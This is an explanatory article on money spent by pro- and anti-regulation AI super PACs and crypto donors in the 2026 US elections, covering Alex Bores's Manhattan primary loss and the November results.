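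Despite the restriction, Anthropic's $40 million probably made the election campaign larger without paying for it directly. The money can pay for staff, polls and advertisements that praise a congressman's views on AI without asking anyone to vote for him, which frees other donors' money for elections. A nonprofit of this kind may spend on elections as long as that is not its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. The more the group spends on education, the more it may therefore spend on candidates.

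Those other donors are mostly unknown. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on federal filings, the three super PACs raised about $29.7 million by the end of September 2026, excluding transfers between them. About $24.3 million of this, or 82%, came from Public First Action, which does not have to disclose its donors. The movement, which complains of secret industry money, was therefore paying for its own advertisements largely with money that voters could not trace. The named donors are mostly AI company staff. Transformer lists $1 million from Amodei, about the same from Peter Lofgren, another Anthropic employee, and smaller sums from people at Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

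### Who outspent whom

Federal filings list what each committee spent on advertisements and mailings for or against named candidates. The broader totals in the last column come from press reports and, for Public First, from the group itself. These totals seem to include issue advertisements.

| Network | Aim | Spent for or against candidates | Broader total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake, 2024 | friendlier crypto rules | more than $133 million | none |
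| Fairshake, 2026 | the same | $166 million | none |
| Leading the Future, 2025–26 | one light federal AI law | $37.3 million | at least $54 million |
| Public First's super PACs, 2026 | stricter AI rules | $26.4 million | more than $63 million |

Leading the Future spent about 40% more than Public First on candidates, but less on the broader count. The final figures fit poorly with the common description of a poor movement facing a rich industry, although that description was fair when Leading the Future announced its first $100 million. However, the table doesn't include the $65 million Meta planned to spend on state elections.

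Larger totals in the press often combine money from both sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies and their leaders, including both Anthropic and Andreessen. That total is a reasonable measure of how much AI money entered politics, but it doesn't show how much of the money opposed regulation.

Crypto donors have backed both sides of the dispute over AI regulation. The clearest link between crypto politics and opposition to AI rules is the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, a main funder of both Fairshake and Leading the Future. Chris Larsen co-founded Ripple, which had helped to finance Fairshake, but his own super PAC, You Can Push Back, supported candidates who wanted to regulate AI. Larsen paid for election campaigns directly, whereas Vitalik Buterin disliked FLI's turn to campaigning. According to *Chris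 Larsen* (McCormick, 2026), Larsen called in December 2026 for an immediate ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

Crypto and the AI risk movement both supported Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, for different reasons. Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million to keep him in the Senate because he sits on the banking committee. Defending Our Values advertised for him because he supports controls on exporting AI chips to China.

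### Alex Bores's primary

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly with a master's degree in computer science, was the chief sponsor of the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran for Congress in a Manhattan district so Democratic that the primary would decide the seat. Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025 and later promised to spend at least $10 million. During the campaign, Bores wrote in an article, *Alex Bores*, that the group's founders had said they wanted to "make an example" of him.

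Think Big ran advertisements telling Manhattan Democrats that Bores had worked for Palantir, whose software helps the immigration authorities deport people. The attack had little to do with the RAISE Act. News Ghana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate* reports that Bores said he had left Palantir in 2019 over that work, and that his lawyers demanded that the group withdraw the advertisements. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, co-founded Palantir.

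Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives the fullest account of the money:

| Spender | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | against Bores | more than $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | for Bores | more than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back (Chris Larsen) | for Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC (AI workers and effective altruists) | for Bores | $2.5 million |
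| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | for Micah Lasher, his main rival | at least $10 million |

Lasher won on June 23 with 39% of the vote to about 35% for Bores. John F. Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg came third with 11%.

Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, considered this a clear defeat for the advocates of regulation. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he said in an article that Encode AI reposted. On this view, the Palantir advertisements worked because they gave left-wing voters a reason to distrust a candidate they might otherwise have liked, and because the margin was small enough for $8 million to matter.

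But Lasher was the favourite before the advertisements started. He had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and for Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. Bores gained ground while he was under attack. His chance of winning on the betting market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the eve of the vote, while Lasher's rose from 61% to 68%. Bores was nine points behind in an April poll, but within four points or ahead in the May polls.

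Leading the Future's attack may have helped Bores. It brought national coverage to a little-known state legislator and prompted AI safety donors to give far more than the super PAC spent. The day before the vote, Piper called the super PAC a "spectacular failure". Bores then lost, which weakens her verdict but does not refute it, because he might have lost by more without the attack.

It is also hard to argue that $8 million defeated Bores while $19 million did nothing for him. Much of the money supporting Bores came late, when extra advertisements probably changed few minds. Together, Bloomberg and Think Big spent about as much on Lasher's side as the AI safety groups spent on Bores's. Lasher was a local politician with better connections than Bores, which is probably the best explanation of the result. The advertisements could still have accounted for part of the four-point margin.

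Lasher, the winner, supported a national halt to building data centres and promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either AI company. Leading the Future also lost support among its own donors. Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million, three times what the group had spent in Manhattan, after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

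### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 (85%) won, and two races were still undecided when NDTV Profit counted. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59%) won. These success rates mostly reflect how many candidates in safe seats each group chose to back, as Fairshake's did.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries and only 5% of their direct spending in contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Focusing on primaries makes sense in safe districts, where the primary winner will almost certainly go to Congress. It also let the groups avoid the general election, when many more people were paying attention and AI had become unpopular. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters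 said AI would do society more harm than good.

Leading the Future's largest expenditure of the autumn was $5.2 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In Montana, the group had helped Aaron Flint win his Republican primary by 30 points, but he lost in November. Trump's endorsement may explain the primary margin better than the group's advertisements do.

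Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Rutinel beat a sitting Republican in a year when Democrats won seats almost everywhere, so Public First probably deserves little of the credit. Its spending more plausibly mattered for Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. She narrowly won renomination in a low-turnout primary with the help of more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee, and that much advertising could have decided the result.

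Winning candidates did not always want what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida but came out in favor of state AI regulation. It also spent $1.1 million supporting Ben McAdams of Utah, who called for federal rules to make sure the technology develops "carefully and transparently". A super PAC can only threaten to oppose such politicians at the next election, and the threat is weaker when most voters disagree with the super PAC. Fairshake's method worked less well for AI than for crypto mainly because, by late 2026, a legislator who gave way on AI risked annoying a majority of constituents, while giving way on crypto had disappointed very few.

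The money may still be useful for stopping bills. After the results, Hunt noted that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", and the Democrats had won about 54 seats. Even if a strict bill reached 60 votes, Trump could veto it. But a bill to override the state laws would ordinarily need 60 votes too, and the 2025 attempt failed even as part of a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. As long as each side can block the other in Congress, SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain in force unless a court strikes them down. That suits the AI risk movement better than its opponents. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 elections.
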